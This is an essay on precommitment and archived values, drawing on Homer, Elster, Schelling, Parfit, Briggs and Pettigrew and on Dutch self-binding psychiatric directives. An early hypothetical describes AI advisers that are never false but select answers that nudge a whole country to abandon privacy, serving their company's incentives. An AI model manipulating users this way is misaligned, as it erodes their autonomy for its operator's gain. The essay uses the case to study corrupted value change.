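# Binding later judgment to archived earlier values

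## What it means to bind later judgment to earlier values

People bind later judgment to earlier values when they record what they care about and give the record some authority over what they or their successors decide afterwards. For example, a patient may sign a directive about treatment in case of a later illness, or a founding assembly may adopt a constitution that ordinary majorities cannot amend. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have proposed computer models of a person or a whole period that would give answers based on that person's or period's values. Here, *archive* means any such record, whether a document, a trained model or a preserved mind.

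One argument for keeping an archive is that values can change for bad reasons. A *corrupted value change* comes from manipulation, illness or error rather than from better reasons or experience. If it happens to one person, friends, doctors or courts may still hold the older standard and notice the difference, but if the same influence has reached everybody, the people who would need to notice the change already approve of it.

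Suppose that almost everyone in a country consults an AI adviser about money, marriage and how to vote. The company behind the advisers earns more when users share more about themselves, and its training has favoured answers that lead them to do so. The advisers never lie, but when several answers are accurate, they pick the one that makes privacy look slightly selfish. After twenty years, most citizens regard closing a door as a sign of bad character, and parliament repeals the laws that protected private letters. A worried member asks for an inquiry. The commissioners, judges, journalists and voters all grew up with the advisers, and they sincerely report that the country has outgrown an old prejudice.

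They might be right. Countries do outgrow prejudices, and a population that has done so also approves of the result, so the commissioners cannot use approval to tell the two situations apart. Even to measure how far opinion has moved, they need something the advisers did not change, such as the old parliamentary debates or a model trained only on texts from before the advisers arrived. The comparison would show that values had moved but not whether the move was for the worse, and the commissioners would still have to decide how much weight the older view deserves.

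### Ulysses and precommitment

The standard illustration of self-binding comes from Book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey* (trans. A. T. Murray, 1919). The goddess Circe warns Ulysses (Odysseus in the Greek) about the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to a meadow heaped with the bones of earlier listeners. She tells him to stop his crew's ears with wax and, if he wants to hear the song himself, to have the crew tie him to the mast and tie him tighter if he begs for release. Ulysses passes on these orders. The Sirens then offer him knowledge, singing that they know everything that happened at Troy and that every listener goes away wiser. Ulysses signals to the crew to untie him, but Perimedes and Eurylochus get up and add more rope. Once the ship is out of earshot, the men take out the wax and untie him.

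Pelc (2026) asks in *Ulysses Unbound* how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In the story, they have unusually good grounds for trusting the earlier one. He gave the order before he heard the song, on the advice of a goddess who knew what the Sirens did to people. The shipmates also had wax in their ears, so they could not hear the song. Without the wax, they would have been no better able than Ulysses to judge whether he should go ashore.

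*The Odyssey Book 12* also shows the same crew without that protection. On the island of the Sun god, Ulysses makes the men swear to spare the god's cattle, and they keep the oath while their grain and wine last. Then Eurylochus, who had tightened the ropes, argues that starvation is the most pitiful of deaths and that they can build the god a temple when they get home. Everyone agrees. Their decision is not obviously irrational, since hunger is a real reason and the oath made no exception for it. But with Ulysses asleep elsewhere on the island, only the men who have just changed their minds are in a position to hold the group to its word.

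What Ulysses did at the mast is *precommitment*: limiting one's later options now because one expects to choose badly later. An arrangement by which a person has others enforce an earlier decision against that person's own later objection is a *Ulysses contract*. The social theorist Jon Elster gave the idea its best-known modern treatment in his book *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), and Rothwell (2025), in *Ulysses Rebound*, sets out the five conditions he placed on it:

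1. The person acts at one time in order to make a certain decision more likely at a later time.
2. The act does not count if every option the person had before is still open afterwards.
3. The act sets off some process in the outside world, so that a private resolution is not enough.
4. Taking the step now is easier than resisting later would have been.
5. The person does something, as opposed to merely leaving something undone.

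In explaining the last condition, Elster observed that almost any scheme of upbringing could be extended until it justified itself afterwards, by producing adults who approve of how their parents raised them. His observation bears directly on the persuaded country.

In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1982) contrasts self-binding with ordinary planning. Someone who reserves a ski holiday in summer wants to follow their winter preferences when winter comes. But a traveler who asks for a hotel room without a television, knowing that the late film will be hard to resist, has an attitude that Schelling expresses as "I now prefer to frustrate my later preferences."

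Schelling's main example is Captain Ahab, whom three sailors hold down while a blacksmith cauterises the stump of his leg. Ahab pleads with them to stop. Schelling first thought this was an easy case, because in Ahab's place he would have thanked the sailors afterwards. Later he questioned what the thanks would prove. A person may also be grateful to someone who hurts a third person to save his life, but that gratitude does not make the act right. Later approval is therefore weak evidence that the restraint was right, even when the case involves only one man and an hour of pain, and nobody has tried to manufacture the approval.

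### Temptation and changed values

Ulysses at the mast is usually read as a man under temptation. He wants to get home, both before the song and after it, but temptation overpowers that wish for a few minutes. Long (2025), in *The ethics of anti-love drugs qua precommitment strategy*, uses the Greek word *akrasia* for acting against a judgment one still regards as better. One of his examples is a diner who has resolved to order a salad but asks for a burger. Binding people in this condition helps them act on a judgment they still hold.

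A change of values is different from giving in to temptation. A woman might enter a convent at twenty, make her sister promise to keep her there, and no longer believe in God at forty. She now thinks her vow was a mistake, so if her sister holds her to it, the sister is enforcing a purpose the woman rejects. *Ulysses Revisited* (Elster, 2000) lists preference change as a reason for self-binding, separate from passion and from inconsistency over time. Archives of values are chiefly a defence against this kind of change, which makes them harder to justify than safeguards against temptation, such as a locked drinks cabinet.

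Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, explains when such a defence makes sense. He imagines a modern Ulysses who will pass a bar called the Sirens on his way home to dinner, where his friends will call out to him. Ulysses may expect to go on preferring dinner, in which case he needs no precaution. He may expect to give in against his better judgment, which is weakness of will. Or he may expect that, at the door of the bar, he will sincerely judge an evening with his friends to be worth more than dinner and a night's sleep. Verbeek argues that even in this third case Ulysses can rationally commit himself beforehand to going home, because he has grounds to think that he judges the two options better now than he will at the door.

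Verbeek then introduces Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls repulsive, has watched older boys act foolishly over them, and expects to do the same. Mark should not commit himself to avoiding girls for life. What is good for a boy at eleven is not always good for him at sixteen, and Mark has no reason to think his judgment will get worse as he grows older. On this account, expecting one's values to change is not a reason to bind oneself unless one also has separate grounds for distrusting the later judgment. In the persuaded country, the relevant evidence would be about the advisers and the company's incentives. Without it, the distance between old and new opinion would count for little.

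Long considers two objections to precommitment that also look stronger once values have changed. The bioethicist Dan Brock called precommitment a "tyranny of the present", arguing that an autonomous person must be free to revise a conception of the good life. Long answers that weakness of will itself prevents people from steering their own lives, so binding gives them back some control. That answer works for the diner but not for the former nun, who is no longer failing to keep a resolution because she no longer has one. John Stuart Mill objected that a binding decision lets a less experienced self overrule a more experienced one. Long replies that people overweight recent experience, so the later self is not automatically wiser. This is plausible for the lonely weeks after a break-up, but much less so for a conviction that someone has held for ten years.

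Temptation also passes, which makes it easier to guard against. Schelling imagines a patient who is allergic to anaesthetic and signs a request that the surgeons ignore his screams. He expects the surgeons to comply, since the man who signed will be back in charge when the pain subsides. After a lasting change of values, the earlier self does not return. Schelling adds that looking for the one authentic self may be the wrong approach. A patient who begs for death every night and is glad to be alive every noon may be authentic both times, and others must then decide how to deal fairly with two selves who want opposite things. Schelling also worries that the wrong self may get "the jump" and use the law to protect its own habits. A *snapshot*, an archive that fixes values as they stood at one moment, can likewise protect the wrong self if it is taken at a bad moment.

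It also matters whether the later person has *decision-making capacity*, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. A person can have capacity for one decision but not another, and can lose it and regain it. Long distinguishes precommitments that take effect once capacity is lost, such as advance healthcare directives, from those that bind a person who still has it, such as the agreements by which gamblers have casinos turn them away. An unconscious patient cannot decide, so earlier wishes can stand in for a decision. If a capable person objects, the earlier wishes compete with a present decision. The citizens of the persuaded country would pass any ordinary test of capacity.

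### What can serve as an archive

Written judgments, such as wills, medical directives, constitutions and statements of principle, are the oldest and most common kind of archive. Their words stay the same, but someone has to work out what they imply for situations the writers didn't foresee.

Models of past people can respond to new questions directly. Developers build them by training or prompting a language model with one person's writings and recorded choices, or by training one only on text written before a chosen date (a *historical language model*). Early versions of both exist, but their answers may come from the model's errors rather than the values of the people it represents.

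An *emulation* would be a computer reproduction of a particular person's brain that thinks as that person would. None exists, but some writers have proposed using emulations as final judges of how values may develop.

### Five questions and three strengths of authority

We can compare arrangements as different as a medical form and an emulated mind by asking the same five questions of each, all of which Ulysses could answer.

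| Question | What it asks | Ulysses at the mast |
|---|---|---|
| Record | What does the archive contain? | A spoken order to the crew |
| Trigger | What puts it in force? | The approach to the island and, for the extra rope, his own plea |
| Interpreter | Who says what it implies for a new situation? | The crew, who cannot hear the song |
| Reach | Which decisions does it govern? | Only whether to untie him |
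| Yielding rule | When does it lose to present judgment? | When the ship is out of earshot |

Rothwell discusses an objection by the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who considers a drinker who hands his car keys to a friend. The arrangement depends on the friend's judgment at midnight, which the drinker does not control. If the drinker's child falls ill at the party, the friend has to decide whether the promise still holds. Rothwell replies that the purpose was to take control away from the drinker, and that a precommitment that turns out badly is still a precommitment. This seems right about the concept, but Waldron's worry still applies to an archive of values, because control passes to whoever reads the archive later. Judges in the persuaded country could quote the old privacy laws exactly and still interpret them in the spirit of the advisers. An individual can at least hand the keys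 to someone who stays sober, but a society may have no such outsider. Rothwell quotes Elster's remark that, apart from international bodies, "there is nothing external to society". This difficulty contributed to the doubts about constitutions as self-binding that Elster records in the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to his 2000 book.

The yielding rule causes the most trouble in practice. Schelling imagines a contract under which a clinic may hold a smoker against his will. When the smoker screams, somebody has to find out why, and may ignore him if he only wants a cigarette. But he may also have learned that he is dying of something else, or scientists may have developed a harmless tobacco, and a decent contract would then let him out. Schelling asks how anyone could design an exit from a commitment whose whole merit is that it has no exit. An inspector can tell a craving for cigarettes from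 a medical report, but may be unable to tell an argument that should release people from the archive from one that has corrupted them.

Archives also differ in how strongly they bind later decisions. Some are decisive, as when doctors withhold a transfusion because an unconscious patient carries a signed card refusing one. Others can block or delay a decision, as when a constitutional amendment must pass twice with an election in between. The weakest are only advisory, such as a founder's letter that trustees read before a vote but are free to disregard. Only the first two kinds resemble the devices on Elster's list, which include removing an option, penalizing it and delaying access to it.

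Schelling regards mandatory delay as the law's chief protection against impulsive choices, and delay does little harm if the archive is wrong. But it works mainly against a self that is in control only briefly. Citizens whose views have shifted over twenty years will still hold them after a one-year wait, unless during that year they consult something the advisers never influenced and are willing to take what they find seriously.

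## Parfit's Russian nobleman and the reasons to trust an earlier self

The best-known philosophical case of someone binding himself against a lasting change of values comes from Derek Parfit's *Later selves and moral principles* (1973). A young nineteenth-century Russian will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that nobody can revoke without his wife's consent. He asks her to promise not to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is only his later self. In middle age his ideals have gone, and he asks her to revoke the document.

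The nobleman's document governs only his estates and takes effect when he inherits them. His wife interprets it, and he has tried to leave her no rule that would let it yield to his later judgment.

Parfit retold the story in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with a small change. In this version, quoted in *Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989), the young man asks his wife to regard the older one as his "corrupted later self". In the 1973 version, he called him only a later self. The word "corrupted" assumes that wealth and age have spoiled her husband's judgment, but what she most needs to ask is whether they have or whether he has thought again and changed his mind.

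### Why the older man may be unable to release her

Normally the person who received a promise can cancel it. If you promise to help a friend move house and she tells you not to bother, you are free to stay at home. Parfit accepts some exceptions. A smoker who has made you promise never to give him cigarettes can't release you by begging for one, because addiction clouds his judgment, and the same goes for Odysseus at the mast. But Parfit asks us to suppose that nothing clouds the older Russian's judgment. If his wife is still bound, it must be because he is, in some sense, not the man she made the promise to.

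Parfit finds that sense in his account of what makes someone the same person over time. He calls two parts of a life *connected* when direct psychological links join them, such as a memory of an earlier experience, an intention later carried out, or a character trait that lasts. *Continuity* is a chain of such links. If a woman of sixty remembers nothing of a certain day when she was ten, she has no direct memory connection to that day, but she has continuity of memory with it if on every day in between she remembered the day before. Connections vary in number and strength. On what Parfit calls the Complex View, being the same person consists only of these links and bodily continuity, so it is fundamentally a matter of degree. On the Simple View, being the same person is a further fact that holds completely or not at all.

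Parfit compares persons with nations. Historians divide England's past into Anglo-Saxon, medieval and later periods, and nobody supposes that medieval England ended on an exact day. We can divide a life in the same way after a marked change of character or conviction, and speak of successive selves. Parfit warns that when we talk this way we mean only that the connections have weakened, not that we have discovered a new kind of thing.

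If the wife sees her husband's life this way, her promise resembles one made to a friend, now dead, to help his children, because the person who could release her is gone. She may feel that doing what her husband now asks would betray the young man she married. Parfit claims only that her attitude is more plausible on the Complex View than on the Simple View. He also admits in a note that the example treats the weakening of connections as morally important, rather than just describing it.

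Beck argues that Parfit has applied his own principles to only half of the story. Parfit holds that a person's promise can plausibly bind only his present self, not his later selves. But if the older man is a different self, the estates will come to that self, and the young man is giving away somebody else's inheritance. Beck adds that twenty years will have changed the wife too, so perhaps she is no longer the self who promised. He also suggests that if her husband's change of ideals counts as a death, she is now his widow, and the document gives a widow no say.

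The more we treat the young nobleman and the older one as different people, the stronger the wife's reason for ignoring the older one, but the weaker the young one's claim to dispose of the land. If they share enough for the young man to make decisions about the older man's property, then the older man should also keep some power to release her from the promise. Beck notes that the older man still has many of the young man's memories, traits and projects, and that she made her promise to her young husband and "not only to the socialist aspect of him".

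Reversing the story raises another difficulty. Suppose a young landlord despises the peasants, fears that he will grow soft, and makes his wife promise never to let him give away an acre. At fifty he wants to give them everything. His connections to his younger self have weakened as much as the socialist's did, so the argument from successive selves gives his wife the same reason to refuse. Most readers who admire the first wife would probably not admire this one. If they are right to treat the two differently, the difference must lie in the values themselves or in how each man came to change them, and the theory of personal identity doesn't address either. Weak connection can even count against the earlier self. Ott (2009) argues in *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* that a directive loses authority as dementia weakens the patient's connection to the self who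 wrote it.

### Whether abandoned values keep a claim

Dan Brock's charge that self-binding is a tyranny applies directly to the Russian. According to Long, Brock makes an exception only where something is wrong with the later decision-making, and Parfit has stipulated that nothing is. Besides his point about weakness of will, Long replies that free choices close off later choices all the time. A man too timid to ask someone on a date may permanently lose the chance to marry her. That is true, but unlike the Russian, the timid man has not arranged for anyone to stop him if he works up the courage to ask the next day.

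Ronald Dworkin was the legal philosopher who did most to defend *precedent autonomy*, the authority of decisions made while competent over one's later, incompetent self. But as Kopeikin notes, he held that a competent person's present autonomy overrides their earlier decisions. *Binding the Self* (*Ethics*, 2023) makes this restriction more exact. It argues that people can authorize others to overrule them later only so far as their earlier instructions are a better expression of the values they still hold than their later words are. Ulysses passes this test because he wants to get home even while he begs the crew to untie him. The older Russian fails it if his socialism is really gone. Parfit starts from the same loss of ideals but concludes that the husband cannot release his wife from her promise.

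Courts have faced versions of this problem. According to Matsumura's *Binding Future Selves*, they traditionally treat the person who entered an agreement and the person later held to it as the same, however much that person's opinions have changed. But some courts have refused to enforce certain agreements between intimates because enforcement would constrain the person's will rather than express it. A judge who reasoned this way about the Russian couple would probably side with the husband.

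Abandoned values might deserve some weight even if they can't bind anyone. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought they deserve none, and found it strange that anyone should decide what to do partly by what he wanted ten years ago. R. M. Hare gave the example of an eighteen-year-old classical scholar who unexpectedly gets the chance to drive trains, his ambition as a small boy. It would be odd for him to hesitate to turn it down.

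Richard Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that Brandt's rule is too strong. In one of his examples, Blandine wanted for years to play in a band. She practised when she would rather have seen her friends, and worked hard at school so that she could support herself as a musician. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music and decided to study particle physics, and she has a university place only because of that earlier work. Pettigrew compares her with Roshni, whose grandmother took hard jobs and gave up painting to educate the family, and died hoping that Roshni would go to university. He thinks it is as reasonable for Blandine to give some weight to what she used to want as it is for Roshni to count her grandmother's wish as a reason. He also argues that people who have justly benefited from certain sacrifices by their past selves sometimes owe it to those selves to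 give their wishes some weight.

An obvious objection is that the grandmother died still wanting what she wanted, whereas Blandine gave up her ambition. Pettigrew answers that if we think of a person as a group of selves, each past Blandine also kept her ambition for as long as she existed. Someone who sees Blandine as one woman who found out what she liked will not be persuaded. The argument also gives little support to the young Russian's claim, because the estates come from his family and not from anything he gave up for the older man's benefit. Even where the argument works, it gives past selves only some weight, which is much less than a veto. In LSE's *Dementia decision making and changing selves*, Pettigrew compares the present self to the head of a university department where the job rotates. The head may favour her own projects a little, but she owes something to colleagues who held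 the post before her or will hold it later.

The right choice can depend on how much weight each self gets. One of Pettigrew's characters, Fernando, can sign an irrevocable agreement to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities, but he expects that at retirement he would rather leave the money to his children. Pettigrew shows that equal weights, though seemingly fair, can favour learning to like an oppressive government over campaigning against it. Suppose that if I campaign, my past, present and future selves would each rate the outcome at 3, for a total of 9. If I learn to like the government, my past and present selves would each rate the outcome at 2, but my contented future self would rate it at 6, for a total of 10. To avoid such results, Pettigrew gives more weight to selves whose values resemble the present ones. This helps Fernando decide today, but it can't settle a quarrel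 between two selves, because the older Russian can apply the same rule and find that it favours him.

Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers people who will regret marrying if they marry and regret staying single if they don't. He concludes that how you would have felt about a life you never led is irrelevant to what is prudent for you. If he is right, a defender of the archive can't appeal to how the Russian would now feel if he had never lost his ideals, and has to rely on what the young man actually wanted. Preference-utilitarians, who judge actions by how well they satisfy people's preferences, have no easy way to do this. Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, argues that each position they might reasonably take on past preferences creates new problems for them.

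How a change in values came about seems to matter more. Bill has been an atheist all his life and has taken pride in facing death without religion, but on his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. Brandt's rule seems to imply that he should send for one, which many people find hard to accept. Pettigrew explains this reaction by arguing that Bill's values have not changed and that he is tempted to act against them out of fear. He then describes Brenda, also an atheist, who sees Michelangelo's *Pietà* in Rome, returns to it every day and comes to believe in God. A car accident on the way home leaves her dying, and when she asks for a priest, few people would tell her to respect her former atheism.

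Pettigrew also explains that we usually ignore our old beliefs because we assume our present ones already include whatever was good in them. If values are even partly judgments about what matters, we can usually ignore old values for the same reason. This assumption fails after a corrupted value change, because something good in the earlier view may have been lost without anyone finding a reason against it.

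### When to defer to a later self

The young Russian expects that one day he will think the land should stay in the family. Should he take this as evidence that it should? On the *reflection principle*, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen introduced in 1984, he should. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, writes it as

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r

where Cr₀ is a person's degree of belief now and Cr₁ the degree of belief at some later time. On the supposition that you will later believe A to degree r, you should believe it to degree r already.

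The appeal of the idea is clearest in an example from van Fraassen's *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995). A weather forecaster announces on the six o'clock news that the chance of rain is 50%, but his own procedures for using overnight data guarantee that he will put it below 20% by eight the next morning, whatever the data are. Something is clearly wrong with the evening forecast. Van Fraassen concludes that a person's present opinion should at least lie within the range of opinions they think they may come to hold.

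He gives a parallel case about values. A boy, Pierino, will trade three marbles for one block, and he knows that in a year he will trade three blocks for one marble. A playmate buys three marbles from him now for one block and sells them back in a year for nine. Pierino ends up with the same marbles and eight fewer blocks, though he regarded each trade as fair when he made it. Van Fraassen no longer rests the principle on arguments of this sort, and Pettigrew denies that being open to such exploitation makes a person irrational.

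Reflection is a principle about belief, so it applies to the Russian's ideals only if he can be right or wrong about who ought to have the land. If he can, then on a strict reading of Reflection he should tear up the document, since he already expects that he will later think it a mistake.

But deferring to one's later opinion would sometimes be absurd. David Christensen imagined a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Knowing that you will take LSQ tonight is no reason to think you can fly. Briggs adds a case closer to a change of values. You are agnostic and are considering a doctorate at an imaginary William James University, where the professors all think that people may to some extent choose what to believe. You expect that a few years there would leave you 90% confident that God exists. Briggs says that what you should believe now depends on whether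 you think the university would ruin your standards of evidence, teach you to notice evidence you had been missing, or do some of each.

The same goes for twenty years as a landowner's heir. The Russian might learn that peasants who receive land without seed or credit soon lose it to moneylenders. Or he might get used to a large house and grow bored with socialist pamphlets.

Briggs therefore qualifies the principle. People should defer to a later belief when they are certain that they will reach it by responding rationally to true evidence. Hardly anyone can be certain of that, so Briggs also derives a version for everyone else:

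Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − D

Here D is the amount by which you expect your later belief to exceed what your evidence will support. For example, suppose you are 90% sure that a magician called Persi knows how a coin landed, and you know that he will convince you completely whatever he says. If he says heads, there is a 90% chance that he knows and a 10% chance that he is guessing, in which case he will be right half the time. So heads is 95% likely. Your later certainty will be too high by 0.05, and your degree of belief now should be 0.95. In the simplest version of the LSQ case, the correction cancels the drug's whole effect, and you should go on thinking that you can't fly.

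Most expected distortions probably resemble Persi more than LSQ. The right response is to discount the later opinion rather than ignore it, which requires some idea of what will cause the change. Verbeek similarly used the boy who should not swear off girls to argue that expecting to change is not a reason for distrust. Briggs makes the same point with a scientist at a small-town university who believes she has made a great discovery but knows that most such scientists come to doubt theirs within three months, and with good reason. If she expects her doubts to rest on sound evidence, she should be less confident today. In Pettigrew's retelling, the Russian has watched many young socialists turn bourgeois. He can infer that he will probably change too, but not whether he will be like the scientist or like someone who has taken a drug. *Diachronic Dutch Books*, a later reply to Briggs, holds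 that many of these counterexamples need adjusting, but agrees that a person can violate the original principle without being incoherent.

People who consult an archive look back from a later opinion to an earlier one, and Spohn (2023) has extended van Fraassen's principle in that direction. Distortion is harder to estimate when looking back. The commissioners in the persuaded country would estimate D using beliefs that the advisers had already shaped, and they might sincerely put it at zero. Their grandparents could have made a more useful estimate if they had known what the company was paid for.

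### The dogmatism paradox

An earlier self who feels sure of being right may decide to disregard every later objection. The philosopher Saul Kripke showed how reasonable this can seem in an argument now called the *dogmatism paradox*. Suppose a woman knows that her brother is innocent of a theft. Then any evidence of his guilt must be misleading. She doesn't want misleading evidence to change her mind, so she resolves to ignore any future evidence of his guilt. Each step looks sensible, but the result is that no evidence could convince her he is guilty.

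The usual reply, from Gilbert Harman, is that people can lose knowledge by learning more. When a credible witness comes forward, the sister no longer knows that her brother is innocent, so she no longer knows that the witness is misleading. This reply works if she is free to reconsider at that point. But she isn't free to if she has made her family promise to keep all such witnesses away from her, because they are enforcing a resolution she made while she still knew he was innocent.

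The young Russian put his wife in the family's position. He asked her to refuse whatever reasons he might later give, good or bad. Her refusal would have been less dogmatic if he had named exceptions, such as a famine on neighbouring estates after their owners gave the land away. A participant in Overcoming Bias' *Future Self Paternalism* describes a looser arrangement, a public pledge that the person "would feel bad about breaking for poor reasons" and that others would think less of them for breaking. This puts pressure on the later self but still allows for good reasons to break the pledge.

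### An illustration with numbers

The following example uses invented numbers to show how the risk of corruption and the cost of mistakes work together. A later self and an archive disagree about a yes-or-no question, so exactly one of them is right. The later self is right with probability 0.8 if sound and 0.2 if corrupted. If c is the chance that the later self is corrupted, the probability that it is right is

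0.8(1 − c) + 0.2c = 0.8 − 0.6c

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, we should follow whichever side is more likely to be right. We should therefore follow the archive only if 0.8 − 0.6c is less than 0.5. This requires c to exceed 0.5, so a mere suspicion of corruption is not enough.

Even this result depends on corruption being systematic. A corrupted self that is right with probability 0.2 does worse than a coin toss, as someone might after years of being pushed in one direction. If corruption only made judgment random, that probability would be 0.5, the later self would be right with probability 0.8 − 0.3c, and at equal stakes the archive would never be the better choice.

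Now suppose that wrongly accepting a change is nine times as bad as wrongly blocking one. The expected loss is 9(0.2 + 0.6c) from accepting and 0.8 − 0.6c from blocking. When c is zero, these are 1.8 and 0.8, and the gap widens as c rises. Following the archive therefore has the lower expected loss at every value of c, even when the later self is known to be sound and has a four-in-five chance of being right.

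| Cost of wrongly accepting a change, relative to wrongly blocking one | The archive wins when c exceeds |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 1 (so it never wins) |
| One half | 0.78 |
| Equal | 0.50 |
| Twice | 0.22 |
| Three times | 0.08 |
| Four times | 0 |
| More than four times | It wins at every c, including 0 |

Unequal stakes alone can thus justify blocking every revision, without any evidence of corruption. Someone can reach that result by describing the dangers of change vividly and saying little about the harm of not changing. The harm of blocking revisions therefore needs to be estimated as carefully as the chance of corruption.

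People who think that accepting a bad change is much worse than rejecting a good one usually argue that a bad change can't be undone, whereas a good proposal can come back next year. This is a fair argument for delay, but a much weaker one for a permanent block, under which a good proposal never gets through and the loss grows every year. In the Russian's case, irreversibility even favours the older man, because he can't take the land back once the peasants own it, but if he keeps it he can still give it away later, though the peasants go on paying rent while he decides.

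The young man would probably have thought that blocking his later self would do almost no harm, since he expected that self to have nothing worth hearing. His estimate came from the same ideals the document was meant to protect. The older man's estimate of the harm would tend to be higher, because it would come from his own later ideals. His wife can't simply adopt either estimate, and she would also have to consider what the peasants stand to gain or lose, which neither man is well placed to judge.

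## Psychiatric directives that overrule a later refusal

Parfit's Russian expected to lose his ideals only once, so his wife had no earlier experience to learn from. People with bipolar disorder often know far more about the change they are preparing for, because it has happened to them before. Imagine a teacher who has had three manic episodes. Each began with several nights of three hours' sleep, and then she decided she no longer needed her lithium. Within two weeks she had spent her savings and fallen out with her sister. Each time she refused help until the police took her to hospital, and later wished somebody had acted sooner.

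While the teacher is well, she can sign a *self-binding directive*, in which a person consents in advance to compulsory admission or treatment during a later crisis. Unlike with other psychiatric directives, the person who signed it cannot revoke it in the circumstances it covers (Potthoff, Finke and colleagues, 2022, *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*). If the teacher stops sleeping and refuses to go to hospital, her doctors are supposed to follow the directive. Even Brock, who called self-binding a tyranny, made an exception where something is wrong with the later decision-making. Much of the dispute about these directives is over when that exception begins to apply.

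### The Dutch procedure

The Netherlands is one of very few countries with a law on self-binding directives. It has had one since 2008, and a new act on compulsory mental healthcare replaced the old rules in January 2020. Under the new act, published in the Dutch government's Officiële bekendmakingen, anyone aged sixteen or over can make a directive if they are able to weigh their own interests in psychiatric care. They write it with the clinician responsible for that care, and an independent doctor or another approved expert states whether the patient has capacity. The patient, the clinician and the institution's medical director then sign the directive. The director sends copies to several recipients, including the care provider and the public prosecutor.

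The directive must describe the circumstances in which clinicians have to give compulsory care to prevent serious harm. It must also specify the care, its maximum duration, the conditions for ending it, how long the directive stays valid, and which relatives to contact. The teacher might ask for admission if she sleeps less than four hours for three nights running and has stopped taking her lithium. She might name the drug that worked last time, limit the stay to six weeks, and let the directive expire after two years.

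Her signature alone does not allow anyone to treat her. When the signs appear, her clinician or the medical director asks the public prosecutor to prepare an application to the court. A psychiatrist who is independent of the care provider and has not treated her for at least a year reports on her symptoms and the harm they may cause. The prosecutor has four weeks from the written notice telling her about the application to decide whether she meets the legal criteria, or six if the medical director gives her time to write her own plan for avoiding compulsion. The psychiatrist's report must be completed within the same period. If the prosecutor applies, the judge hears her, must rule within three working days rather than the usual three weeks, and can authorise up to six months of compulsory care.

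No single person therefore decides that the trigger has been met. The judge also has to apply the ordinary criteria for compulsory care: the patient's disorder must be leading to serious harm, there must be no voluntary or milder option, and the treatment must be proportionate and likely to work. One psychiatrist interviewed for *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) believed that his patient's directive would allow treatment before the patient reached the threshold of serious harm. But the law's article on court authorisations makes no exception for directives, so how much earlier a court will act seems to depend on how broadly it interprets "serious harm".

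The three-day limit also speeds up only the last step, so the teacher's savings would be gone before the whole procedure was finished. A manic episode can develop within days, while the procedure can take more than four weeks, according to a comparison of three European countries also titled *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*.

A draft bill on the government's consultation site, Internetconsultatie.nl, would create a separate, shorter route. The psychiatrist would report specifically on whether the circumstances described in the directive had occurred, and the prosecutor would have to decide as soon as possible. Once the prosecutor had applied to the court, the clinician could begin temporary compulsory care without waiting for the ruling. Members of van Melle's team have instead proposed that the psychiatrist and a person the patient trusts apply together and that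 a judge decide within 24 hours. This would be almost as fast, and a judge would still hear the patient before anyone used force.

The patient can change or withdraw a directive before it expires, but only by repeating the steps used to make it, including the capacity statement and the signatures. This stops the teacher from withdrawing the directive during an episode. It also makes withdrawal harder when she is well and has simply changed her mind, because she still needs an independent assessment and two other people's signatures. An expiry date limits how long she can be bound by a directive she no longer wants.

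### What patients say they want

The largest study of patients' opinions is an online survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to the 20,134 people on its mailing list in October 2017. One question was whether a "self-binding statement" was a good idea, meaning that others should respect a person's care plan even if that person no longer agreed with it during an episode. Of the 932 respondents with bipolar disorder, 719 (77%) answered "definitely yes" or "probably yes" (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021, *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*). Van Melle and colleagues report 69%, but the published counts work out to 77%.

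Gergel and colleagues also analysed the reasons that 565 of these people wrote down. In this group 82% were in favour, 12% against and 7% undecided. Among the supporters, 89% wrote that illness distorts their thinking. One, who had already given staff permission to detain them if necessary, wrote that this "gives back the power to me".

About half of the opponents had practical worries, such as a plan going out of date before anyone used it. Two-fifths thought their judgment during an episode could still be valid, and the same proportion objected on grounds such as self-respect or human rights. One opponent enjoyed being manic, got important things done in that state and did far more damage when depressed, but expected a psychiatrist to press for treatment of both mania and depression. The respondent seems to be describing a settled opinion, though doctors may regard it as a symptom. If this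 person drafted a directive under pressure from a psychiatrist, it could record the psychiatrist's values.

The survey is weak evidence of how many patients would sign a directive like the Dutch one. Fewer than 6% of the people on the mailing list completed it, even counting carers, and those who did may have been unusually interested in planning their care. The question began with the statement that some people thought the idea was good, and it did not mention force. However, support for the idea does not seem to come mainly from people who have never experienced compulsion. A third of those who gave reasons had been involuntarily detained, including 36% of supporters and 25% of opponents.

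### Experience in the Netherlands

Between February 2020 and October 2021, Van Melle and colleagues interviewed people who had used directives that courts can enforce: seven patients with a directive, thirteen professionals and one policy expert. One patient explained that without a directive nobody could admit them in time, because they never became dangerous enough. A psychologist described a woman whose hospital stay could double if she started medication late. Directives could also make force unnecessary. The policy expert had seen people continue treatment voluntarily at home because having a directive gave them enough peace of mind.

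Other directives failed when patients needed them. One woman's directive asked for medication as soon as she entered hospital, but her outpatient team took a week to tell the ward that it existed. A man's directive asked for biperiden instead of an antipsychotic during psychotic episodes. Biperiden treats the side effects of antipsychotics but not psychosis, so his doctors probably withheld it for medical reasons. He concluded that they withheld it to save money, and told the interviewer that after twenty years he was done with psychiatrists. Someone should have told him during the drafting that no doctor would follow that instruction.

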